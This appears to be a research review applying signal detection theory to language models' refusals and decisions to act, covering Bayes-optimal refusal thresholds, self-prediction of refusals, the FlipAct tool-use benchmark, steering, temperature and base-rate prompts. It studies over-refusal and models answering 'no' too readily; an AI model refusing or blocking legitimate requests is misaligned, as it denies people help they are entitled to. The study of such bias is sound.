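Both probabilities are for this particular request, given the evidence. The cost of an error means how much worse it is than the right response to the same request. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the request is harmful equal the odds before seeing any evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more common this strength of evidence is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If a share p of all requests is harmful, the model should refuse when the likelihood ratio exceeds

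β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss]

With two normal curves of equal width centred on d′/2 and −d′/2, the likelihood ratio at position x is e^(d′x). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = ln β / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the formula in this form. Landy measures from the centre of the harmless curve instead of the midpoint, which adds d′/2.

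Suppose d′ is 2.4, 1% of requests are harmful, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false refusal. Then β = 99/50 = 1.98, and c = 0.683/2.4, or about 0.28. The model should refuse 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones. It should lean slightly toward helping, even though misses are so much worse, because harmful requests are so rare. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| | Best c | H | F |
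|---|---|---|---|
| 1% harmful, a miss 50 times as costly, d′ = 2.4 | +0.28 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| A miss 500 times as costly | −0.67 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% harmful | +1.25 | 0.48 | 0.007 |
| d′ = 4 | +0.17 | 0.97 | 0.015 |

If answering a harmful request is 500 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a model with a d′ of 2.4 is right to refuse 30% of harmless requests. Better discrimination helps much more than any change in the criterion. Raising d′ from 2.4 to 4 cuts the total harm from errors by about 80% and reduces both kinds of error.

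The formula can also be used to calculate how much worse a miss would have to be than a false refusal to justify a model's criterion. If 1% of requests were harmful, the average criterion under Gupta and Tanwisuth's vague prompts would be best when a miss was about 30 times as bad as a false refusal, compared with about 41 times under the most detailed prompts. For Claude Opus 5, the claude.ai prompt would prevent 22 harmful responses in 100,000 requests and add about 376 false refusals, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 17 times as bad.

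These figures assume that harmful and harmless requests are as hard to tell apart in ordinary use as in the tests. XSTest's harmless requests are deliberately misleading, and most people ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets, so false refusals should be much rarer in ordinary use. Accuracy on a benchmark is an even worse guide to the right criterion. Of the 850 requests that the open models answered, 71% were harmful. With a d′ of 2.4, the criterion that maximizes accuracy on that mix is −0.36, which would make a model refuse far too readily in the example where 1% of requests are harmful.

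Röttger and colleagues accept some false refusals for the sake of safety, partly because a false refusal "does not obviously cause harm itself". This is reasonable when someone asks about a video game, but less so when someone asks what suicide is, which is one of the paper's harmless test questions. The harm done by a mistake varies between requests, so the best criterion varies too.

Anthropic has chosen different criteria for different subjects. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company set a "wider safety margin" for the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests because the model is better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some harmless uses as a result. A more capable model can do more damage when a miss lets it help the wrong person, which lowers the best criterion. The formula therefore supports the direction of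 the change, but judging its size would require Anthropic's estimates of how much harm each kind of error does and how common attacks are.

Landy notes that people are poor at choosing a criterion when one kind of case is rare. Later sections cover how well researchers can steer a model's criterion and whether stating the base rate helps.

### Can models predict their own refusals?

If a model could reliably tell in advance which requests it would refuse, a company could send the doubtful ones to a person. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests, each worded three ways, covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful. In this test, yes means "I will refuse", and the correct answer is whatever the model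 then did.

| | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama had the second-highest d′ but the lowest accuracy, because it predicted many refusals that did not happen. With the criterion at the midpoint, the same d′ would have given an accuracy of 95%. Llama's published figures are slightly inconsistent, however. Its d′ and c imply that it wrongly predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered, but it was wrong on 31% of the requests it consistently answered. The 31% figure would put its d′ nearer 2.8, and its bias toward predicting refusal would still account for most of its errors.

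Claude Sonnet 4 made a similar mistake less often. It wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and compliance only 3 times. It erred most often on requests that Gondil had rated "likely harmful", where 21% of its predictions were wrong. He suggests that the model recognized these requests as harmful but used a stricter criterion for refusing than for predicting a refusal.

Discrimination was worse on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. GPT-5.2's d′ was 1.78 on the requests it nearly always answered and 0.51 on those it usually answered. Much of this drop was unavoidable. Each request had three wordings, so "usually answered" generally means that the model refused one of the three, and predicting well requires identifying which one. Always predicting compliance would be right about 67% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 66% of the time.

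The number of wordings also undermines another of Gondil's findings. Three replies can produce only refusal rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, yet he took the near absence of rates between 40% and 60% as a sign that models are rarely undecided.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis counted partial refusals. When he counted only full ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 57% and Llama's stayed at about 80%, which reversed their order.

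High confidence was useful only in models without a strong lean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its top confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. For Llama, only 76.3% of the top-rated predictions were correct, a lower share than among all its predictions. Having a person review Llama's less confident predictions would therefore leave most of its errors in place, but moving its criterion could remove many of them.

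A high d′ on this task does not show that a model has special knowledge of itself, because anyone who can see that a request is harmful can guess that a chatbot will refuse it. Gondil did not compare each model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about that model, as Song did for grammar judgments.

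## Judging whether an action is warranted: a criterion measured on a common scale

Gupta and Tanwisuth could compare the criteria of their open models because the models had all answered the same requests. Criteria from two different tests are much harder to compare. The measure c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between a test's yes items and no items, so it changes when the items change, even if the model stays the same.

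Suppose that harmless acts average 0 on a scale of evidence that an act is wrong, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a model calls an act wrong whenever the evidence exceeds 1.5. One test mixes harmless acts with grave wrongs, which average 4 with the same standard deviation. The model says yes to 99% of the wrongs and 7% of the harmless acts, so c is −0.5. Another test mixes the same harmless acts with petty wrongs, which average 1 with the same standard deviation. The model says yes to 31% of the wrongs and 7% of the harmless acts, so c is +1.0. The model seems to lean towards yes on the first test and towards no on the second, although its threshold is 1.5 on both.

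Measuring the evidence inside the model doesn't solve this problem, because the scale then differs from model to model. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models that had to decide whether to call an outside tool. They found some internal features that were active when a model called the tool and others that were active when it didn't, and used the difference in average activity between the two sets as the evidence. All six models favoured calling when the two sets were equally active. The difference at which a model was undecided varied by several orders of magnitude between model families, probably because Gemma models work with larger numbers internally. Shi and colleagues therefore treat it as a measure of bias within a single model. Answer probabilities have a similar drawback. Laubrock found that scores for texts of the same kind were much more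 spread out in post-trained models than in the base models they came from.

Dong and colleagues instead computed the evidence from the facts of each question. Their test, FlipAct, describes a physical situation and a tool, and the model must say whether using the tool is wise.

### Two tools and two rooms

In one set of four questions, a room is either very dry or dangerously wet, the goal is to bring it back to normal, and a person uses either a humidifier or an industrial dehumidifier. Each tool helps in one room and does harm in the other. All four questions require knowing what the tool does and what the room needs. If a model's answers depend on the tool but not on the state of the room, it will give the same answer for each tool in both rooms and get half the questions wrong.

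The evidence score, ΔU, is how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

Here v is the room's distance from normal, negative if the room is dry and positive if it is wet. The words "slightly", "very" and "dangerously" stand for distances of 1, 2 and 3. The tool's direction, δ, is +1 if it adds moisture and −1 if it removes it, and μ is its strength, from 1 to 3. For the dehumidifier in the very dry room, ΔU = |−2| − |−2 − 3| = 2 − 5 = −3. The right answer is yes whenever ΔU is above zero.

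| Room | Tool | v | v + δμ | ΔU | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dry | Humidifier | −2 | 0 | +2 | Yes |
| Very dry | Industrial dehumidifier | −2 | −5 | −3 | No |
| Dangerously wet | Humidifier | +3 | +5 | −2 | No |
| Dangerously wet | Industrial dehumidifier | +3 | 0 | +3 | Yes |

Some questions have a score of exactly 0 because the tool is too strong. An ice bath has a strength of 2, so a person who is slightly hot (+1) ends up slightly cold (−1). Under the rule, this counts as a no because the person is no better off.

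FlipAct has 1,880 such questions on temperature, light, moisture, electrical circuits, seals, and loose or jammed parts. For every situation, half the answers are yes and half are no. A classifier that saw only the wording did no better than chance on new situations and tools, so the answers can't be predicted from the wording alone.

The tool descriptions are the weak point, because they came from two language models and no person checked each question. A third model agreed with them on a tool's exact strength only about two-thirds of the time, though it was never more than one step off. When Dong and colleagues introduced errors at that rate, the tested models kept almost the same ranking, and their criteria moved towards yes. Such errors therefore can't explain why most models said yes too rarely.

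### The slope and the crossing point

Because every question has a score, Dong and colleagues could fit a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The slope, a, measures discrimination, because a steeper curve means the answers depend more on the evidence. The criterion, τ, is the score at which the model answers yes half the time. A model that followed the rule without bias would have a τ near 0. A positive τ means the model answers yes less often than the rule warrants.

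Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B have almost the same slope (0.58 and 0.57) but different criteria (τ = +0.14 and +2.68). The fitted curves give yes-rates of 75% and 40% for a tool that improves matters by two steps, and 22% and 6% for one that makes them worse by two steps. Accuracy was 69% for Qwen3-32B and 62% for Qwen3.5-27B, and nearly all of that gap comes from the difference in criterion.

Perception researchers use the same curve. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, for instance, it describes how people judge which of two stimuli is larger. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* explains that trial-to-trial fluctuations in the criterion flatten the curve, just as pooling answers given under different criteria lowers d′.

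### What 44 models did

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Within a family, discrimination generally increased with size. In the Qwen3 family, for example, the slope rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The newer Qwen3.5 family was the exception, peaking at 9 billion.

They then checked whether FlipAct's two measures agreed with d′ and c on four other tests. The table shows the correlations across 18 models.

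| Test | What the model must decide | Slope a with d′ | τ with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Whether a listed function fits a request | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| QuestBench | Whether a problem gives enough information to solve it | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Call | Whether to call a tool, ask for details or decline | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| When2Tool | Whether a task needs a tool | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Discrimination correlates well with three of the four tests. These correlations barely change when model size is held constant. When general knowledge is held constant instead, they fall to between 0.52 and 0.55, so some of the correlation probably reflects overall ability.

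The criterion τ was well determined for 21 of the 39 models that ran without step-by-step reasoning. Eighteen of the 21 had a positive τ, meaning they said yes too rarely. Size did not determine a model's criterion, since two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral-Small had values of +2.18 (version 2501) and −1.10 (version 2506).

τ can also vary within a given model. With reasoning switched on, it fell from +2.67 to +1.57 in Qwen3.5-27B and from +2.78 to +1.69 in Qwen3-8B, with no significant change in discrimination. Laubrock likewise concluded that a criterion is a property of a model and its prompt together.

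All 44 models are open, and commercial models may make different errors. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a different paper from Shi and colleagues' work with the same main title, found that GPT-5.5 made unnecessary tool calls and missed useful ones, and moving its criterion would not fix both problems.

### Models respond to the sign of the evidence, not its size

The curve assumes that yes-rates climb steadily with the evidence score. They do not. These are the median yes-rates of the 21 models:

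| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The rates jump once, between −1 and 0, and are nearly flat on either side. The models accepted tools that were slightly too strong about as often as helpful ones. Every question with a score of 0 involves a tool that is slightly too strong, so the data can't show whether the models are too lenient or the rule is too strict. Many people would also put a slightly overheated person in an ice bath and take them out early. When nothing needed fixing, the models said yes only 8% of the time, so they were not indifferent to pointless actions in general.

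The flat stretches make τ hard to interpret as an amount of evidence. In 9 of the 21 models, the yes-rate never reached 50% at any score, so only the fitted curve crosses that level, and τ is the point where it does. τ is also unstable between runs with the same wording. It was +2.18 in one run and +3.33 in another for Mistral-Small 2501, and +1.85 and +3.66 for Phi-3.5-mini. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign of τ and how it ranks the models.

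In practice, τ is almost a restatement of c and d′:

τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 · c/d′

The ratio c/d′ gives the criterion's position as a fraction of the gap between yes items and no items. On FlipAct's scale, that gap averages 3.22 and its midpoint is −0.09. Because c is divided by d′, τ partly reflects discrimination. Two models with the same c of 0.5 get a τ of about 2.6 if d′ is 0.6 and about 1.25 if d′ is 1.2. This accounts for some of the fall in τ as models within a family get larger.

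It also brings back the problem that FlipAct was meant to solve. Suppose a model says yes to 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones, rates close to the median model's, regardless of the size of the score. Its τ would be about 1.1 on a test with scores of only +1 and −1, but about 3.4 on a test with scores of only +3 and −3, even though it behaved the same way on both. The sign of τ would still be meaningful, and so would a ranking of models that had answered the same questions. But the size of τ can be compared across tests only if the models respond to the size of the evidence.

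### A high threshold or a preference for "no"

A model could answer "yes" too rarely because it requires strong evidence before approving an action, or because it is biased toward the word "no". To separate the two, Dong and colleagues used flip pairs, asking 16 models the original question and three reversed versions, such as whether using the tool was a mistake. In the reversed versions, "no" means that the person should use the tool.

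A high threshold makes a model reluctant to approve the action under either wording. A preference for "no" makes it look strict under the original wording and lenient under the reversed one. If τ_d is the threshold and b is the preference for "no", then

τ (original) = τ_d + b

τ (reversed) = τ_d − b

The threshold is therefore the average of the two crossing points, and the preference is half their difference. The reversed values in the table are calculated from the published τ_d and b, which are averages over the three reversed wordings.

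| | τ, original | τ, reversed | Threshold τ_d | Preference for "no" b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |
| gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +3.10 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |

Gemma-2-27b and GLM-4-32B look equally strict under the original wording, but for different reasons. Gemma-2-27b usually answered that using the tool was not wise and also that it was a mistake, so it disapproved of using the tool. GLM-4-32B usually answered "no" to both questions, so its apparent strictness was a preference for the word "no". The same was true of the three Qwen3.5 models in this experiment. The low yes-rate of Qwen3.5-27B in the earlier comparison with Qwen3-32B is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence it needs to judge an action warranted.

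Seven of the other 12 models stayed strict under all three reversed wordings: Yi-1.5-34B, Qwen3-14B, phi-4, Mistral-Small 2501 and three Gemma models. The remaining five also had a positive τ_d, but the evidence for them is weaker because either their criterion changed sign under one wording or the curve could not be fitted properly. In Qwen3-8B, the preference for "no" (+1.39) was larger than the threshold (+0.95).

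JEV, a model from TypeSafe AI, provides another check. It returns the probability that a statement is true and generates no text, so its output can't reflect a preference for one answer word. Its τ was +1.35, which shows that strictness can arise without a preference for "no".

### Moving the criterion

Dong and colleagues also tried to change how readily a model acts without changing its discrimination. One method was activation steering. A model represents the question it reads as a long list of numbers. The researchers found the direction in which these numbers differed between questions the model answered yes and questions it answered no, then shifted the numbers in that direction while the model worked on new questions.

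On When2Call, steering increased the share of tool calls in all five models of the main experiment. In Mistral-Small 2501, it rose from 37% to 55%, the criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, and accuracy dropped by three points. Steering preserved discrimination partly by design, because the researchers allowed only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. The shift for phi-4 disappeared when they chose the strength on half of the examples and measured the shift on the other half. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards calling the tool. Only four of these had a shift that was at least three times that from random directions and mostly independent of directions already linked to refusal and flattery.

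The other method, distillation, made the change permanent. The researchers trained each of four models to match the answer probabilities of its own steered copy on half of the FlipAct questions, then tested it on the other half.

| | a, before → after | τ, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | +2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | +1.88 → +0.86 | 65% → 70% |
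| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 → 0.35 | +2.17 → +0.30 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral-Small 2501 | 0.59 → 0.42 | +3.47 → +0.19 | 59% → 62% |

None of the changes in slope was statistically significant, but Mistral-Small's drop of 0.17 is large enough that the test can't rule out some loss of discrimination. Five other tests give better evidence because their results can be used to calculate AUC, which does not depend on the criterion. AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value for every model.

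The new criterion carried over to six other tests, with c moving towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and test. Whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the model's starting c. On QuestBench, gemma-3-12b started with a c of +0.91, and its balanced accuracy rose by 6 points. On When2Tool, Mistral-Small started at −1.44, already far too ready to say yes, and its balanced accuracy fell by almost 10 points. The formula for balanced accuracy predicts both changes. A developer therefore needs to know which way a model is biased on a task before correcting it. Fifty labelled examples were usually enough to choose a safe adjustment. Where the model answered with a fixed word or letter, adding a constant to that answer's score worked about as well as steering.

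Distillation mostly taught the models to prefer the word "yes". Under the reversed wordings, where "yes" means that the tool is a mistake, they became less willing to approve the tool. The shifts were also smaller on the two tests without a yes-or-no answer. On When2Call, where the model picks one of four replies, the criterion c shifted by 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.55 to 1.97 on QuestBench. But the shifts on the two tests without a yes-or-no answer were even smaller for two models trained only to say "yes" more often, so distillation also made the models somewhat more ready to act in general.

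Even if steering leaves the slope unchanged, the curve can't show what changed inside the model. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* points out that, in monkeys' choices, raising all the evidence has the same effect on the curve as lowering the criterion. Steering might have lowered the model's criterion for using a tool, or it might have raised its estimate of every tool's usefulness.

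Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised the slope by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and brought τ close to zero. The gain in discrimination did not carry over to other tests, so the models had apparently learned about FlipAct's tools rather than about when to act.

### Does a strict model stay strict elsewhere?

A model's τ often seems to be a poor predictor of its c. The correlation between them is close to zero on QuestBench and When2Call, and the higher correlation on BFCL depends on three models. The mix of items can't fully explain this, because all the models answered the same questions on each test, so an unusual mix would shift their criteria in roughly the same way. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the small number of models, the format of the tests, or the lack of any general readiness to act.

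JEV's criterion, c, on When2Call depended on which answers were available. When JEV judged whether calling a tool was right, c was −1.15, a strong lean towards calling. When it could choose between calling, asking for details and declining, c was +0.02. Many of the requests lacked a necessary detail, and JEV mostly chose to ask for it when it could. A yes-no test of moral judgment may likewise make a model look quick to condemn if, given the option, it would have answered "it depends" or asked about the circumstances.

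### What a moral version would need

FlipAct's questions are practical: using a humidifier in a damp room is foolish, not morally wrong. But its matched design would be easy enough to copy for moral questions. Suppose Ben has asked a friend either to tell his sister about his illness or to keep it from her, and the friend either tells her or stays silent. Each act is right in one situation and wrong in the other, so a model that always condemns revealing a secret will get half the answers wrong.

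*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a related design that psychologists use for moral dilemmas, the CNI model, which requires four versions of each story. In one story, a hospital director must decide either whether to give a volunteer a drug that would stop an epidemic but kill her, or whether to let her out of quarantine to save her life. The versions vary whether acting does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act. From the answers, the model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). This preference for inaction is a kind of response bias, and in people it is the least stable of the three, with a test-retest correlation over one month of 0.41, compared with 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N. In the published example, the director acts by answering yes, so this design would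 also need reversed wordings, because a language model that prefers the word "no" would otherwise appear to prefer inaction.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave CNI dilemmas to six language models. Each model rated how acceptable each action was, first alone and then after discussion with copies of itself. Averaged over the models, discussion significantly raised approval only where acting did the most good and respected the norm. Keshmirian and colleagues interpreted this as greater sensitivity to consequences. But these results compare ratings before and after discussion within each version of the dilemmas, and a model that had become more willing to approve of any action would also give higher ratings.

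Moral versions are also hard to match. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reports the objection that the norm against killing is stronger than the norm requiring people to stop others from killing. Swapping one for the other therefore changes the strength of the evidence as well as its direction. In FlipAct, a rule can account for such differences because it assigns every tool a strength.

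The biggest obstacle is the lack of an agreed scale of moral evidence, though people can supply ratings. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, students rated wrongness from 0 to 100, guided by fixed examples such as a noise disturbance at 1, a fatal stabbing at 35 and a bomb that kills 20 people at 70. Fixed examples help because, as *Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes, a bad act often seems less serious when it follows a worse one. Without them, the ratings would depend on the mix of acts in the survey, just as c depends on the mix of items in a test. Researchers would also have to check that a model's yes-rate rises with the rated wrongness. If it jumped once and stayed flat, as in FlipAct, the crossing point would again depend on which acts they had chosen.

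A scale also needs a zero to show that a model is too strict or too lenient. In FlipAct, zero means that the tool leaves things no better and no worse, which is easy to accept for a damp room. *Think Before You Lie* varies how much someone would lose by being honest and records whether a model recommends deception. A researcher could use such data to find the loss at which each model recommends lying half the time, then rank the models by it. Calling any of them too ready to lie would require agreement on how large the loss must be before a lie is acceptable.

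## Shifting the criterion on purpose: temperature, stated base rates and corrected probabilities

Signal detection theory assumes that an influence on response bias moves the criterion without changing discrimination. This was mostly true of the system prompts that changed models' refusals and the steering that made models readier to use a tool. Questions with undisputed answers, such as whether an AI wrote a text, allow a stricter test, because a change in d′ can't come from a doubtful answer key.

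### Temperature changes the answers too

A language model picks each word at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model gives every possible word a score ℓ, and the word's probability is proportional to e^(ℓ/T), where T is the temperature. The model almost always picks the most likely word when T is near 0, and often picks unlikely words when T is 2.

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli asked whether temperature moves a model's criterion, as changing the rewards for each answer does for people. He registered his predictions, then ran 168,000 trials in which three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered factual questions at seven temperatures. As evidence, he used the log-probability of the model's answer, adjusted for length. The AUC in the table measures how well this evidence separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones on trivia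 questions.

| | AUC, T = 0.1 → 2 | c, T = 0.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 0.75 → 0.86 | −2.51 → −1.43 |
| Llama 3, instruction-trained | 0.74 → 0.81 | −2.85 → −2.07 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 0.62 → 0.76 | −2.88 → −2.56 |

Raising the temperature moved the criterion but also raised AUC, so temperature does not change the criterion alone. The models had not become better informed, since their accuracy fell. When experimenters change the rewards for people, the stimuli stay the same, but a higher temperature makes a model write different answers. Many of the new mistakes are probably easy to detect because their probability is so low.

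Cacioli also tried prompts that asked for bolder or more cautious answers. The cautious prompt moved the criterion, c, by at most 0.11. It also lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25 and led the two instruction-trained models to refuse 8% to 11% of the questions, so it seems to have disrupted the task more than it moved the criterion.

The probability a model gives an answer also reflects how natural the wording is. When Cacioli supplied correct answers himself, the models usually gave them lower probabilities than their own mistakes. They did give the correct answers much higher probabilities than random wrong ones.

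### Unequal variances in practice

Here the slope s is the standard deviation of the evidence for wrong answers divided by that for right ones. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across the three models. The base model's slope was close to the 0.8 typical of human memory, and those of the instruction-trained models were mostly between 0.52 and 0.63. Cacioli's explanation is that the evidence is very strong for some right answers and weak for others, while wrong answers are guesses of middling probability.

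A slope this far from 1 makes d′ depend heavily on the criterion. If z(H) = a + s·z(F), where a is a constant, then moving along the line changes d′ by

Δd′ = [2(1 − s)/(1 + s)] · Δc

With a slope of s = 0.55, moving the criterion c by 1 changes d′ by 0.58, more than twice the change at the human slope of 0.8. These slopes come from the probabilities of written answers, so they may not hold for yes-no questions.

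The measure dₐ allows for unequal variances but still assumes normal distributions. If that assumption holds, AUC should equal Φ(dₐ/√2). For the Llama 3 base model at a temperature of 1, dₐ is 1.45, which implies an AUC of 0.85. The measured AUC is 0.84. For the instruction-trained version, dₐ is 1.39, which implies an AUC of 0.84, but the measured AUC is 0.77.

This affects Cacioli's conclusion that instruction training had mainly moved the criterion. He based it on finding almost the same dₐ in the two versions and a difference of 0.48 in c. But the base model also discriminated better when measured by AUC, which is safer to use here because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

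### Telling a model how common each answer is

Laubrock tried to move the criterion more directly, by telling the model how often each answer would be right. He tested six base models, trained only to predict text, and their post-trained versions, which the developers had turned into assistants. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. In an added sentence, he told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were written by AI.

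Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at both shares, so the criterion could not move. The cleanest test is the 14 comparisons in which the model did not answer this way at either share. The criterion moved reliably in all 14, while d′ changed by 0.10 on average and reliably in only three.

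So the theory's assumption held approximately. A change of 0.10 still matters when two models differ by only a few tenths, so Laubrock compared versions of a model only on identical prompts.

Bayes' rule, which gave the best criterion for refusals, also gives the size of the shift that an ideal judge would make. Going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

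The base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted, with shifts of 3.67 to 10.93. The base version of Gemma 3 4B shifted least, as if the shares had been 48% and 52%, and the post-trained Gemma 3 12B shifted most, as if they had been about 0.4% and 99.6%.

These conversions treat a model's log-odds as its beliefs, which favors models that give extreme log-odds about everything. Relative to the spread of each model's scores across texts, the stated share still had more influence after post-training in five of the six families. Wording also mattered, as naming the human share first in the sentence reduced the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61.

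Telling a chatbot the base rate will therefore probably move its criterion in the right direction, but not by the right amount. A constant answer can also be reasonable. If a judge has a d′ of 0.5 and knows that 80% of texts are by AI, its best criterion is −1.39/0.5, or about −2.8, which means answering "AI" to more than 99% of the texts.

### Information that never reaches the answer

No criterion would have made the models good at recognizing AI texts, because most of their answers had a d′ near or below zero. Yet the models had the information needed to tell the texts apart. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, and their median d′ was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Even a classifier that only counted words reached 1.73 on the chats, so some of this information was available from the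 words alone.

With identical prompts, post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families, and d′ fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. Two other wordings of the question gave a similar average, but d′ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

Several models rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts, which response bias can't cause. For example, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but these features were more typical of the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal.

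A probe trained on a base model's representation of a text worked almost as well on the post-trained version, so post-training had left that representation mostly unchanged. To find what had changed, Laubrock swapped internal states between the versions of two models. From the middle layers onward, swapping the states for the words after the text, which included the question, transferred much or all of the change in judgments, while swapping the states for the text itself had no effect. In the lower layers of one model, the states for the text carried part of the change.

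Post-training can also make models' answers better at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, with d′ values of 0.80 and −0.88 respectively. After the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to the test's maximum for Apertus.

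The training data may explain why the two tasks went in opposite directions. For both models, the data for that stage contained thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but Laubrock found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text. He then trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles. The resulting d′ was 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with about zero after training with random labels.

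On the chats, however, the model retrained on correct news labels had a d′ of −0.58. Features that indicate AI writing in news often indicate human writing in chats, and the retrained model applied the news rule to both.

All these models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may misread texts less often. A probe also shows only that the information is present in a model, not that the model could use it.

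### Warning a model about costly mistakes

A sensible judge needs more evidence before giving an answer that would have serious consequences if wrong. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested whether models do this without being told how. They gave three models released in 2025 at least 10,000 sentences per condition. In three separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The prompt either described one of the two answers as risky or mentioned no risk.

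In the table, the second answer counts as yes, so a warning about the first answer should lower c and a warning about the second should raise it.

| | c, first answer risky | c, no warning | c, second answer risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sentiment | −0.63 | +0.25 | +0.93 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | −1.21 | −0.13 | +1.00 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | −1.43 | −0.03 | +0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, sentiment | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
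| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, speech or writing | −0.43 | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, missing "the" | +0.39 | +0.36 | +0.83 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, sentiment | +0.14 | +0.39 | +0.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, speech or writing | −0.27 | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, missing "the" | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.57 |

GPT-5's criterion shifted a long way in the right direction every time. The other two models' criteria usually shifted in the right direction too, but by less, and each barely changed in response to one of the warnings.

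The formula for the best criterion, c = ln β / d′, lets us calculate from these values how much worse a model treated one error than the other. GPT-5's d′ on the sentiment task was about 3.2. Assuming the two kinds of sentence are equally common, GPT-5 acted as if a wrong first answer was about 8 times as bad as a wrong second answer when the first was risky. When the second was risky, it acted as if a wrong second answer was about 20 times as bad as a wrong first answer. DeepSeek's criterion shifted in the right direction after a warning against the first answer, but still slightly favoured that answer.

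Discrimination mostly stayed the same. Of 27 comparisons of d′, 19 showed no significant difference, 4 showed a difference too uncertain to matter in practice, and 4 showed a clear change. The largest clear change was in GPT-5's search for a missing "the", where d′ differed by 41% between no warning and a warning about the first answer.

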